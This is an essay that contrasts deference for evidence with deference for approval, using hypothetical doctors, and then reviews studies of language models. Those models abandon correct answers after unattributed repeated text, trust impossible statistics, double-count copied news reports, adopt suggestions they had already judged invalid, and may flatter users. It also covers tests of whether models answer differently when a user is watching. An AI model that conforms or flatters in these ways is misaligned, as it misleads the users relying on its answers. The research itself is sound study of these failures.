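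The collapse argument fails on either view. Even a pragmatist who thinks Ben's promotion is a good reason for him to believe in the drug doesn't think the promotion is evidence about the drug. Alice and Ben may both be rational, but in different senses.

Practical considerations might also affect how *much* evidence someone needs, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Fogal (2024), in *Reasons and belief*, distinguishes it from the view that practical considerations are themselves reasons for belief. Suppose Alice tells a colleague that the drug works, but when a patient's life depends on the answer, she says she doesn't know. A defender of encroachment could say that she needs more evidence when the stakes are higher. Leary thinks pragmatists can plausibly explain such cases by saying instead that the stakes give her a practical reason to withhold belief, without changing how much evidence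 she needs. On both accounts, Alice changes her answer because of its consequences, not to please anyone. She could be 95% confident both times, so an experimenter who wants to detect conformity should ask her for a probability.

### What the agreement depends on

Alice's agreement depends on how good the panel is, and Ben's depends on what the panel will think of him. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, uses dependence of this general kind to define knowledge. He thinks that someone who truly believes a claim knows it only if two further conditions hold:

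- if the claim weren't true, he wouldn't believe it;
- if the claim were true, he would believe it.

The second condition requires more than his believing a true claim, because it also covers slightly different situations in which the claim is still true. Nozick imagines a person floating in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. If he weren't in the tank, he wouldn't believe that he was. But the psychologists could just as well have made him believe that he wasn't in one, so he fails the second condition. When both conditions hold, Nozick says that the belief tracks the truth.

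Ben comes close to meeting these conditions. A good panel would probably have said yes if the drug worked and no if it didn't, and Ben would have agreed either way. His position is still a little like that of the man in the tank, because the hospital could have appointed worse cardiologists and he would have agreed with them just as readily. How much this matters depends on how easily the hospital could have appointed them.

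So Alice and Ben differ in whether they track the *evidence*, not quite in whether they track the truth. Alice tracks the evidence, as Model A does, and Ben, like Model B, doesn't.

Tracking the evidence can also be easier than tracking the truth. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a chute that has never failed and believes, correctly, that the bag is now in the basement. He seems to know this. Yet if the bag had snagged, he would still have believed it was there. Alice is in the same position if her panel has an excellent record. She would still have believed the panel if it had made one of its rare mistakes, but this doesn't show that she ignores the evidence.

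### Five tests

Suppose Alice and Ben both start at even odds that the drug works. They know that each cardiologist is right 80% of the time, and that the panel, whose members partly influence each other, is right 95% of the time. Both now say they are 95% confident that the drug works. Five changes to this case would distinguish Alice from Ben.

| What changes | Alice (information) | Ben (approval) |
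|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the panel turns out to be right only half the time | Falls to 50% | Stays at 95% |
| Copying: eleven members simply repeated the twelfth's opinion | Falls to 80% | Stays at 95% |
| Audience: nobody will see the answer | Stays at 95% | Falls, perhaps to 50% |
| Punishment: cardiologists who dissented in the past lost their posts | Falls to about 65% | Stays at 95% or rises |
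| Contrary trial: a large trial that the panel hasn't seen finds no benefit | Falls to about 32% | Stays at 95% |

The reliability test can show whether someone's confidence moves in the right direction and by the right amount. If the panel had been right 70% of the time, Alice should report 70% confidence in its view. But news of a bad record might also damage the panel's standing, and Ben would then lose less by disagreeing with it. The test therefore works best if the panel keeps its power over him.

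The copying test largely avoids this difficulty. If the eleven copied blindly, their agreement adds no evidence and Alice's confidence falls to 80%, but twelve senior colleagues still expect Ben to agree.

The audience test changes the approval at stake but not the evidence. Ben never considered the evidence, so if he has nobody to please, he may well go back to 50%. But people can come to believe what others have rewarded them for saying. If this has happened to Ben, he will say 95% in private too. So a changed answer is good evidence that he wanted approval, but an unchanged one is only weak evidence that he didn't.

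In the punishment test, Alice realises that the panel might have endorsed the drug out of fear. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that it would have said yes whatever its members thought, and that it is otherwise as reliable as before. It would then endorse 97.5% of the drugs that work and 52.5% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.86, which gives Alice 65% confidence that the drug works. Ben learns that disagreement is more dangerous than he realised, so he has more reason to agree. This test is especially useful because the same news should push the two in opposite directions.

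Suppose the contrary trial's result is 40 times as likely if the drug is useless as if it works. Alice's odds that the drug works then fall from 19 to 1 to 19 to 40, a probability of about 32%.

Four of the five tests give Alice and Ben new information, so a Bayesian might give the same answers as Ben. Ben might say, for instance, that he stays at 95% in the reliability test because he doesn't believe the report about the panel's record. An experimenter could then ask him about a panel at a distant hospital with the same reported record. If he says 50% for that panel and 95% for his own, a general distrust of such reports can't be the reason. He could still claim to know something special about his own colleagues, and the experimenter would have to ask what it was.

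### Why people defer and how the consensus arose

A person can be following the evidence when she defers to experts who were themselves conforming. The word "conformity" makes it easy to miss the difference between why she agrees and why they do.

| | The experts judged independently | The experts agreed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Defers for information** | Alice trusts a panel whose members assessed the trials separately. | A Soviet farmer trusts the biologists who endorse Lysenko, and has no idea that dissenters risk the Gulag. |
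| **Defers for approval** | Ben agrees with the same panel to please its members. | A young Soviet biologist endorses Lysenko's theory to keep his post. |

The farmer has done nothing wrong. Biologists usually know more about biology than he does, and he would trust them less if he found out about the threats. But the consensus he relies on is worthless as evidence, so he fails to track the truth even though he follows the evidence available to him. Ben comes close to tracking the truth, but not by following the evidence.

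Nozick discusses a similar case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. A dictator is killed, and the newspapers report it in their first edition. Later all the country's media deny the story. If the regime ordered the denial, everyone who believes the denial is in the farmer's position. One man never hears it and continues to believe, correctly, that the dictator is dead. Nozick thinks even he doesn't know this, because he would have believed the denial if he had heard it.

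The table leaves out some ways a consensus can arise. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, lists three kinds of consensus that aren't based on knowledge. Experts may agree in order to promote some aim other than the truth, as Lysenko's supporters did to stay safe, which is called a non-cognitive consensus. They may be right by luck. Or they may be systematically misled, which Miller calls epistemic misfortune.

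The old consensus that acid causes stomach ulcers looks like a case of misfortune, since nobody had to threaten doctors into accepting it. Miller also gives an example of biases that happen to coincide. Leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most fundamental doctrines but all reject homosexuality, and Miller thinks their agreement adds no credibility to that view. So agreement can be worthless as evidence even if nobody was pressured into it.

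### When both motives are sufficient

Carla, a third junior doctor, trusts the panel and also wants to please it, and either motive alone would have led her to say 95%. If she learns that the panel is unreliable, she still says 95% to please it, so the reliability test makes her look like Ben. If her answer is secret, she still says 95% because she trusts the panel, so the audience test makes her look like Alice.

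Nozick's own conditions face the same problem, as he recognises. If a fact causes a belief that something else would have caused anyway, the belief may not depend on the fact. Barrington argues that counterexamples to Nozick's theory are easy to find once one understands the role of causation in it. Nozick describes a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, others would tell her he was well to spare her feelings, so she would believe it either way. She still seems to know that he is well, because she can see him.

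Nozick's solution is to hold fixed the method she used to form her belief. Zhao shows that it matters how one does this. Suppose the grandmother's eyesight is so bad that she could mistake a sick person for a healthy one. One could ask whether, if her grandson were ill, she would believe *by looking at him* that he was well. She wouldn't, but only because she would be relying on what other people told her, so the answer doesn't show that her eyesight is bad. A better question is what she would believe if he were ill *and* she looked at him. Zhao doesn't accept this as a general condition on knowledge either, because it would imply that Ernie doesn't know where his rubbish is.

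None of the five tests works on Carla by itself. The better question for her is what she would say if the panel were unreliable and she had nobody to please, so an experimenter should test all four combinations of a good or bad panel and a public or secret answer. If Carla drops to 50% only when the panel is bad *and* her answer is secret, each motive was enough on its own. The copying, punishment and contrary trial tests also work for her once her answers are secret.

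### When disapproval is evidence

Competent people often disapprove of an answer because it is wrong. Suppose Alice tells the cardiologists that the drug doesn't work before she knows what they think, and they frown. If they frown at 80% of mistaken answers and 20% of correct ones, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of her being mistaken. She should become less sure of her answer even if she doesn't care whether they like her. If she had already known that they disagreed, the frowns would have been predictable and added little or no evidence.

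This complicates the audience test, because someone who answers in secret also misses the information in other people's reactions. The test still works if nobody reacts until everyone has answered.

The punishment test needs a similar restriction. If the hospital dismissed dissenters because they had invented data, Alice has no reason to trust the remaining cardiologists less. The punishments weaken the panel's verdict only if the hospital would have punished cardiologists for dissenting even when they were right. The reliability and copying tests still work unchanged. A frown from someone who is only guessing isn't evidence about the drug, so Alice can ignore it, but Ben will still mind it. The contrary trial test also works, as long as Alice and Ben answer before anyone reacts.

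### When public answers differ from beliefs

Like some of Asch's participants, a doctor may agree aloud with a panel she thinks is wrong. She may also call a drug merely promising when she is almost certain it works. All five tests go wrong if the experimenter treats what she says as what she believes.

Payment for accuracy can narrow the gap. Let p be her real confidence that the drug works and x the confidence she reports. Suppose she receives V × [1 − (1 − x)²] dollars if it turns out to work and V × (1 − x²) dollars if it doesn't. With nothing else at stake, she does best on average by reporting x = p. If reporting x also brings her approval worth c × x dollars, she does best by reporting

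x = p + c / (2V)

If the formula gives more than 100%, she should report 100%. Suppose her real confidence is 60% and c is $7. She should report 95% if V is $10 and about 64% if V is $100.

The experimenter can't pay her for accuracy until someone finds out whether the drug works, and paying her won't reveal whether a wish for approval has already changed what she believes. The audience test still works, since it is designed to detect a difference between public and private answers, but it doesn't show why she holds her private belief. The other four tests still work only if she answers in private or the experimenter observes something more revealing than her words, such as which drug she would choose for her own father.

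### When the panel's opinion replaces other reasons

Ben will hardly respond to reading a trial that the panel has already considered, but the same is true of anyone who practises pre-emption. Calling Ben a conformist for this reason assumes that pre-emption is wrong.

The test works better with a trial that the panel hasn't seen, because Constantin and Grundmann's version of pre-emption lets a layperson respond to one. But he might also doubt his ability to interpret the trial and wait for the panel. If the panel then withdrew its endorsement, he and Ben would both change their answers. So failing to respond to a trial is only weak evidence of conformity, but responding while the panel still disagrees is better evidence against it. The other four tests still work, because even a defender of pre-emption has a reason to follow the panel only if it is reliable.

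### When the reward follows the truth

In the examples so far, the approval that Ben wants doesn't depend on whether the panel is right. Suppose instead that the hospital pays him for each judgement about a drug that later trials show to be correct, and he finds that he earns most by agreeing with the panel. Like the prize for accurate eyewitnesses, the payment increases his agreement by giving him a reason to care whether the panel is reliable. If he would drop to 50% confidence on learning that the panel was guessing, his agreement is driven by the incentive and also tracks the evidence.

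Suppose the hospital pays him for agreeing with the panel, and the panel has always been right. His past answers may be identical to those of someone paid for being right, and no number of them would reveal the difference. The reliability, copying, punishment and contrary trial tests still work, because each gives him a reason to think the panel may be wrong this time. The audience test fails if a computer pays him automatically and nobody else sees his answers.

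Even if the hospital rewarded him only for being right, he may have learned just to agree with the panel. If the panel was right in every case he learned from, he may have formed a habit of repeating its verdicts, and he would then fail the reliability test.

The hardest case is when people reward Ben for passing the tests. Suppose he learns to discount unreliable panels to impress supervisors who like juniors to do so. He will now give the same answers as Alice in the reliability and copying tests. If he would also do this when his supervisors couldn't see him, he has become an evidence-tracker, even though he learned to be one for approval. Alice may have learned the same way, from teachers who praised her for weighing evidence well. But if Ben discounts bad panels only while his supervisors are watching, he is still conforming to please people. An experimenter could find this out by hiding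 his answers from the supervisors as well as from the panel.

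## How language models weigh expert labels, reliability and repeated claims

Alice agrees with the cardiologists because they are reliable, and Ben agrees because he wants their approval. A language model might instead adopt an answer simply because it has just appeared in the prompt, whoever gave it. Hu and Qu (2026) tested this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* by repeating a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone.

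Researchers studying conformity in language models usually tell a model what several people or other models answered, then count how often it changes its own answer. Hu and Qu point out that such a prompt both introduces other speakers and repeats an answer. Either could cause the model to switch.

### Removing the speakers

Hu and Qu used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. They took multiple-choice questions from seven datasets covering school science, professional knowledge, common misconceptions and several kinds of reasoning puzzle. Each trial had four steps:

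1. The model answered a question, and the experimenters recorded the probability it gave to each option.
2. They chose the wrong option that the model had found most likely.
3. They added six lines saying that this option was the answer, and asked the question again.
4. They counted how often a model that had been right the first time was now wrong.

The six lines supported the same option in every condition, and only the speakers changed. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain a change in their answers.

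| What the experimenters added | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, suggesting no answer | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from six named people, in conversational language | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of six expert professors | 79.4% |

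The wrong answer had most of its effect even when it was attributed to no one. Models abandoned correct answers 12.9 percentage points more often when the wrong answer was attributed to the expert panel, and less often when it was attributed to numbered people.

When the six lines named an option that didn't exist, such as E on a question with four options, models abandoned only 15.2% of their correct answers. So they weren't just reacting to an interruption. Rewording each line made almost no difference (65.9%), so they weren't reacting to exact repetition either.

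Two other results suggest that the 66.5% overstates how persuasive the text was. When the six lines repeated the *correct* answer, models that had already given it still abandoned it 25.7% of the time. When two of the models had to answer in their own words, without answer options, they abandoned 75.4% of their correct answers after reading the speakerless text and about 49% after a plain request to double-check. Some of the changes therefore reflect these models' tendency to change their answers when asked a question again.

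### Whether text without a speaker is evidence

A statement with no speaker could still be evidence. People often paste text into a prompt because they think it is true, so a model could reasonably give it some weight. Hu and Qu favour this interpretation. They think most of the effect is informational influence, and that describing the source changes how much weight the model gives the text.

They tested this on two of the models by keeping the six lines the same and changing a short description of where they came from. The lines overturned 98.9% of correct answers when the prompt attributed them to a retrieved reference, 98.7% for an expert and 91.5% for a person. When the prompt called them an unrelated random string, they still overturned 52.0%. A random string is no more likely to name the right option than a wrong one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it shouldn't change the models'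 answers. A request to double-check overturned only 7.5% of these models' answers on the same datasets. The models responded to the description, but the lines often changed their answers even when the prompt gave no reason to believe what the lines said.

The changes in probability were also very large. When models abandoned a correct answer, whoever the speaker was, that answer had started with an average probability of 90%, while the option the experimenters pushed rose from 6% to about 85%. In a case with these average figures, the odds move from 15 to 1 against the pushed option to at least 5.7 to 1 in its favour, which would take a likelihood ratio of at least 85. Three independent cardiologists who agree, and are each right 80% of the time, provide a ratio of only 64.

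The number of speakers mattered less than it should have, since six independent people should be much more convincing than one. On the same two models, one named speaker overturned 51.3% of correct answers and six overturned 62.7%. A single line with no speaker overturned 91.6%, more than six named speakers did. Six identical lines overturned 74.7%, so the models didn't treat repetition as extra support.

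The word "expert" also had little effect on its own. On questions where the model was initially less than 90% confident, labelling each line "Expert 1", "Expert 2" and so on increased the share of answers overturned by 1.9 percentage points. The sentence introducing a panel of expert professors added another 8.8 points.

The models' agreement with anonymous lines in a prompt could be driven by incentives, even though the absence of a speaker to please seems to rule out normative influence. Training may have rewarded these models for using whatever text a prompt contains, and copies trained without that reward might ignore the anonymous lines.

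It is hard to know how far these results apply to the models that most people now use. All six models date from 2024, are small, and answered without writing out any reasoning first. A more capable model might detect that the six lines have no speaker. Size alone may not help, though the experiment can't show what happens in much larger models. Among three Qwen models, the share of answers overturned by text with no speaker rose with size, from 62% to 73% to 92%. But the largest of the six, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, was the least affected, at 42%.

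### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested four more capable models: Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. They asked yes-or-no questions and told the model that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer had an even chance of being right, whatever the label.

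The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer when all nine others had given it.

| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Suggestions from friends had about the same effect as suggestions from other language models. That effect was small on the reading questions, because the models being tested got 10% to 12% of those wrong even when nobody suggested an answer.

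In a second experiment, the models received opposite answers from a person and another language model. They rarely changed the answer they had given without advice. When they did change it and the person was an expert, they moved towards the expert's answer in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of question. When the person was a friend, the figure was only 28% to 40%.

These results show that the label matters, but not that models respond to it instead of reliability. The experts were right only half the time, but a model that saw one question at a time couldn't have detected this. Experts are usually more accurate than friends outside the experiment, so a model that had learned to favor reliable sources would also follow the experts more often.

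Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far Llama 3.3 70B's probabilities moved on the reading questions. When nine experts gave the wrong answer, the odds of that answer rose by a factor of about 2,900. When nine friends gave it, the odds rose by a factor of about 10. These shifts would be correct if the people in each group were independent and each expert was right about 71% of the time and each friend about 56%. Neither accuracy rate is unreasonable for strangers whose track record is unknown, but assuming that all nine are independent is generous.

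Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that models may have learned to treat experts as strong evidence, or to comply with cues about whom to defer to. Their results fit both explanations because their experiment changes the label and gives no information about anyone's accuracy.

### Checking what a source says

A source's own words can show how far to trust it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Each model read a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated a quantity, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. In the main comparison, one source disagreed with the other three, and the experimenters varied how that source supported its figure.

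In one version, the source described a sensible method but reported impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, based on 2,400 customers. If about three quarters of those customers had stayed, the interval should have been about 3.5 points wide. These statistics should have earned the source no extra trust, but adding them to the description of the method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did.

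When a source used technical language to describe a method that didn't suit the question, the models gave it hardly more weight than a bare claim. So they responded to one sign of reliability, whether the method sounded right for the question, but mostly failed to notice when the numbers were impossible.

The models could often detect the errors. When asked to review the source's claim on its own, every model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time, but none caught an impossible significance level in an advertising example more than 23% of the time. They also criticised every sound claim they reviewed, so the request for a review seems to have prompted criticism whether or not a claim was flawed.

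In the conversation, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the impossible interval in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they did question it, they still endorsed the source about half to three quarters of the time. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still estimated 52% to 55%, close to the source's 49% and far from the others' figure of about 82%.

Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist naming the exact errors to look for. They conclude that no instruction reduced the models' trust in the bad statistics without also reducing their trust in the valid ones. Their figures for two models look somewhat better. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenter), the checklist reduced GPT-5.4's reliance on the dissenter by 0.22 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.04 when they were valid. For Opus 4.5, the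 reductions were 0.39 and 0.18. However, a user would need to know what was wrong with the statistics already to write such a checklist.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between checking an answer and using the result. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve models, which received suggested answers from sources such as users and software tools. Their account of how a model combines a suggestion with its own view is close to Bayes' rule:

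odds after the suggestion = (odds before)ʷ × a factor for the suggestion

The exponent w measures how much of its own opinion the model keeps. Bayes' rule requires w = 1. If w were 0, the suggestion would replace the model's opinion completely, as in pre-emption. On arithmetic questions, the models' w values were between 0.20 and 0.65.

For example, a model calculates 4 × 28 + 15 and assigns odds of 9 to 1 in favour of 127, the correct answer, over 137. A calculator then returns 137. Suppose this result should shift the odds by a factor of 4 towards 137. By Bayes' rule, the odds should fall to 9/4, which still favours 127. But if the model raises its initial odds to the power w = 0.4, they shrink to 9⁰·⁴, or about 2.4, and dividing by 4 gives 0.6. The odds now favour 137, although the calculator's result was too weak to justify the change.

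The models stayed closer to their own answers when a user suggested a number than when a tool reported the same one. That may be sensible, since calculators are better at arithmetic than most people. But in a set of logic puzzles, models that had correctly judged a suggested answer to be invalid still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when they had to give an answer. This is hard to defend, even on Constantin and Grundmann's view that a layperson may set aside his own reasoning for an authority who has evaluated the evidence better. A model that has already found the suggestion invalid has good reason to think that its source did not evaluate the evidence better.

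### Reports that share a source

A model can judge experts well individually and still fail to discount those who copied each other. According to *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), the experiments in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found that people systematically count information from a common source more than once. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) describes a failure to distinguish true consensus from false. A model that makes these mistakes errs in the same way people do, but the sizes of the errors can't be compared because the experiments on people and on models use different tasks.

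It is usually hard to say exactly how much a model should discount reports that share a source, so *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses puzzles with exact answers. In each puzzle, two sources each produce three reports on whether a claim is true, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt gives the claim's starting probability, which reports share a source, and how strongly the errors of those reports depend on each other. The model then has to give the probability that the claim is true.

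Shao and colleagues used four levels of dependence. When dependence is 0, the three reports from a source err independently. When it is 1, they repeat what the source says, so they are either all correct or all wrong. The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide, and how confident someone who starts at even odds should be after seeing them.

| Dependence | Worth in independent reports | Confidence from even odds |
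|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

The two middle values are slightly lower than the effective-number formula would give, because the reports are yes-or-no verdicts and not numerical estimates.

To see whether a model adjusts for dependence, Shao and colleagues compared two weights. Write A for the weight it gives to three reports that agree, and S for the weight it gives to a source whose reports split two to one. More dependence should lower A but leave S alone. In a split, one yes and one no cancel out, and the remaining report is worth exactly one report however dependent the three are. The measure is

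D = A(0.3) × S(0.6) − A(0.6) × S(0.3)

where the numbers in brackets are levels of dependence. A perfect reasoner gets 1.70 × 1 − 1.27 × 1, or about 0.43. A model that ignores dependence has the same weights at both levels and scores 0. So does a model that just becomes more cautious when it reads that reports are dependent, since that shrinks both weights by the same proportion.

Shao and colleagues gave nearly 3,000 of these puzzles to four commercial models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 0.43, and almost all their answers were within 0.001 of the correct probability. Two cheaper models did worse, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 0.22 and GPT-6 Luna at −0.04, neither clearly different from 0. Haiku gave agreement too much weight at every level, and treated three fully dependent reports as worth 2.9 independent ones. Luna tended to stay close to the starting probability.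 The four models averaged 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.34, mostly because of Opus and Sol. Those two also had some reasoning enabled while the cheaper two didn't, which may explain part of the difference.

### When counting once makes answers worse

A common remedy for double counting is to tell a model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tried this by asking the models to use the earliest report from each source and ignore the other two. When the reports were independent, the instruction made Opus and Sol worse, because following it meant discarding four of the six pieces of evidence.

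Suppose all six reports say yes and are independent. Starting from even odds, someone who uses all six should be 98% confident, while someone who uses only two should be 78% confident. The instruction can also reverse the answer. If the first report from each source says no and the other four say yes, all six reports together give 78% confidence in yes, but the two first reports alone give 22%.

Opus and Sol had been answering almost perfectly, and they followed the instruction just as closely on all 744 puzzles with independent reports. This raised the average squared difference between their answers and the correct probability from almost zero to 0.044. That increase is about a third of the error that even a perfect reasoner can't avoid on these puzzles, because six fallible reports never make the answer certain. When reports fully depended on their source, the instruction did not increase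 the models' error, because the second and third reports added no evidence.

The instruction increased Haiku's error by 0.030 on puzzles with independent reports. It reduced the error by the same amount when the reports were fully dependent, because Haiku had been counting those reports nearly three times. Luna seldom followed the instruction correctly, but its answers to the puzzles with independent reports improved slightly.

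Reports from the same source can still add evidence if they aren't just copies. Three doctors who discuss the same trial, for example, may each notice something different. A gentler note worked better for Opus and Sol. It stated that copies add nothing, that other reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid giving these reports too much or too little weight. This note caused almost no loss at any level of dependence.

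### Copied news reports

The puzzles specified how dependent the reports were, but newspapers seldom do. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because the sample included only about 28% of the collection's articles and many copies would have had their match outside it.

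They then invented people and outlets and asked four models whether false claims about these people were true. The models could rely only on the reports in the prompt. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
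| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Three reprints of one story provide no more evidence than one report, so a model that used the note correctly should accept the claims about as often as it does after a single report. The note had no effect on the two smaller models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected, rejecting every claim, including true claims about invented people, though it had accepted 64% of the false claims after one report. In the copying test, Alice becomes less confident in the drug without concluding that it is useless.

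Gemini 2.5 Pro looks better when it can also answer "unsure". It then answered "unsure" for 89% of the claims after one report and for all of them after three reports with the note, which is much closer to what it should do. Having to choose between true and false had exaggerated its reaction. But without the note, it still accepted 59% of the claims after three copies, up from 11% after one report.

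Well-known names didn't make the claims more convincing. When Metales and colleagues attributed the three identical reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 50% of the claims, compared with 76% for invented outlets. For phi4, the figures were 55% and 90%. The two models may have treated identical text from three rivals as a sign of copying, rather than simply trusting the famous names.

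Removing the copies worked more reliably than explaining them. In a simulated stream of news, Metales and colleagues showed the models only one report from each detected group of copies. This reduced the share of copied lies the models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims by at most 4.2 points. Counting each group once does little harm here because exact copies add no evidence. But the method depends on finding the copies, and the text-matching program found none of 200 articles that another language model had reworded.

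Bara proves that no method can solve this problem in general using only the content of reports. Three analysts who predict that a company will default may have studied its accounts, its bank payments and its suppliers, or they may all have read the same credit report. Their predictions could be identical in both cases, but a reader should be much more confident in them in the first case.

In an experiment with more than 20,000 calls to a language model, Bara had the model write reports about documents and then combined the reports with formulas. When a formula wrongly treated all reports on one piece of evidence as independent, the range it gave contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32. A program that grouped similar reports didn't solve the problem. Changing how the reports presented their content changed the program's estimate of the number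 of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of sources changed it by only 0.04. The experiment didn't test how well a model would discount repeated reports itself.

### Current models on the reliability and copying tests

On the copying test, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol do almost perfectly when the prompt includes figures for how dependent the reports are, and fairly well with less information. In an exploratory run, Shao and colleagues replaced these figures with verbal descriptions on a four-level scale. Neither model could then calculate the exact answer, but both still gave agreement less weight when dependence was higher. Opus scored 0.43 and Sol 0.52, compared with the correct 0.43. The scores of Haiku and Luna were again not clearly different from 0.

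If the prompt doesn't identify the sources of reports, even a perfect reasoner can't know how far to discount them, but it can still follow Goldman's advice to novices and not assume that they are independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked this caution when it accepted every false claim that three differently worded reports supported. Opus 5.5 is newer and might do better.

The puzzles also partly test whether a model takes reliability into account, because it can't solve them without using the stated accuracy of 65%. Opus 5.5 and Sol clearly can use such a figure in a puzzle, but they may not do so in ordinary use. The models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment could recognise an impossible interval when asked to review it, but usually let it pass in a conversation. Opus 5.5 might likewise solve the puzzle about six reports but trust twelve cardiologists too much if the only evidence that eleven of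 them copied the twelfth is on page 30 of a long document.

A better reliability test would keep the expert label and change the experts' track record, as the Alice and Ben test does. If a model stayed just as confident in an expert panel after the panel's record got worse, it would be responding to the label. The test alone wouldn't show whether the model learned to do this by imitating human writing or because its training rewarded agreement.

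## Whether language models agree in order to please

Ben agrees with the cardiologists because he wants their approval. Many researchers explain sycophancy in language models similarly, saying that models trained on people's preferences learn to agree because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) think this account overstates the role of approval. They argue that when a model accepts a user's false claim, it is largely treating it like any other claim in its prompt, and giving it more weight than it deserves.

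### Users, professors and track records

Shapira and colleagues tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. They used questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. They took questions a model had answered correctly, added a sentence supporting a wrong option, and counted how often the model switched to it. To make the wrong option tempting, they chose the one another model picked as most plausible.

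The models followed a user who wrote "I believe the answer is C" more often than they followed a friend's opinion that the user passed on. But credible sources, such as a professor or a textbook, changed their answers far more often than the user did. An answer from a lookup tool was especially influential, and for most models it had nearly as much influence when the user reported what the tool had returned. In another experiment, a professor supported one wrong option and the user supported a different one. Models that gave up their own answer usually sided with whichever source seemed more trustworthy, often by a large margin, whereas a model that agreed only to please its user should have sided with the user.

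The experimenters also described the same independent source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed it more often when its stated accuracy was higher. This is close to the reliability test that separates Alice from Ben, and the models' answers changed in the right direction.

It is harder to say whether they changed by the right amount. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. If a source's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, a source that is right 90% of the time is 0.9 / (0.1/9) = 81 times as likely to name an option when that option is correct as when another one is. For a source that is right half the time, the ratio is 9. Suppose a model gives its own answer a 90% chance of being correct and the source's option 5%, which is odds of 18 to 1. The better source should shift the odds to 4.5 to 1 in favour of its option, so the model should switch,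 even if the source is wrong on this question. The weaker source should leave the model's own answer ahead by 2 to 1. These ratios are probably too high, since a real source would make the most tempting mistake more often than the others. Still, some of the switches to wrong answers may have been reasonable. Shapira and colleagues accept this, and judge a change of answer by the support available at the time.

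### Hiding the answer from the user

A model might respond to good evidence and still tell users what they want to hear. To test for this, Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and could reply, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

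Models that ignored who would see their answers would have produced the same result, so the experimenters added a second decision. The model had to choose between "RELAY" and "SAFE". In one version, "RELAY" earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while "SAFE" earned 0.4 points either way. A model trying to earn points should choose "RELAY" only when the user can see the response. Shapira and colleagues report that the models understood who would see their answers and used this information when it mattered.

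This is the audience test, and the models responded as Alice would. But in both conditions the experimenters had told them that only factual correctness affected their score, and that the user's approval never affected their training or reward. If the models believed this, hiding the answer from the user took away no reward for pleasing them. It is as if the hospital told Ben that agreeing with the panel would never help his career, then checked whether he agreed more when the panel was in the room.

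As with Ben, a habit created by approval can outlast the approval. This possibility matters even more for a model, because its parameters are normally the same whoever reads the answer. So the experiment is good evidence that these models don't work out who is watching and adjust their answers to suit, but much weaker evidence about whether past rewards for agreement made them so ready to agree. Only a comparison with differently trained copies could show that.

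### Models that resist everyone

Next, Shapira and colleagues compared how often each model adopted a position different from its own. On half the questions, the model started with the wrong answer and the user or source suggested the right one.

| Model | Adopted the user's position | Adopted a credible source's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
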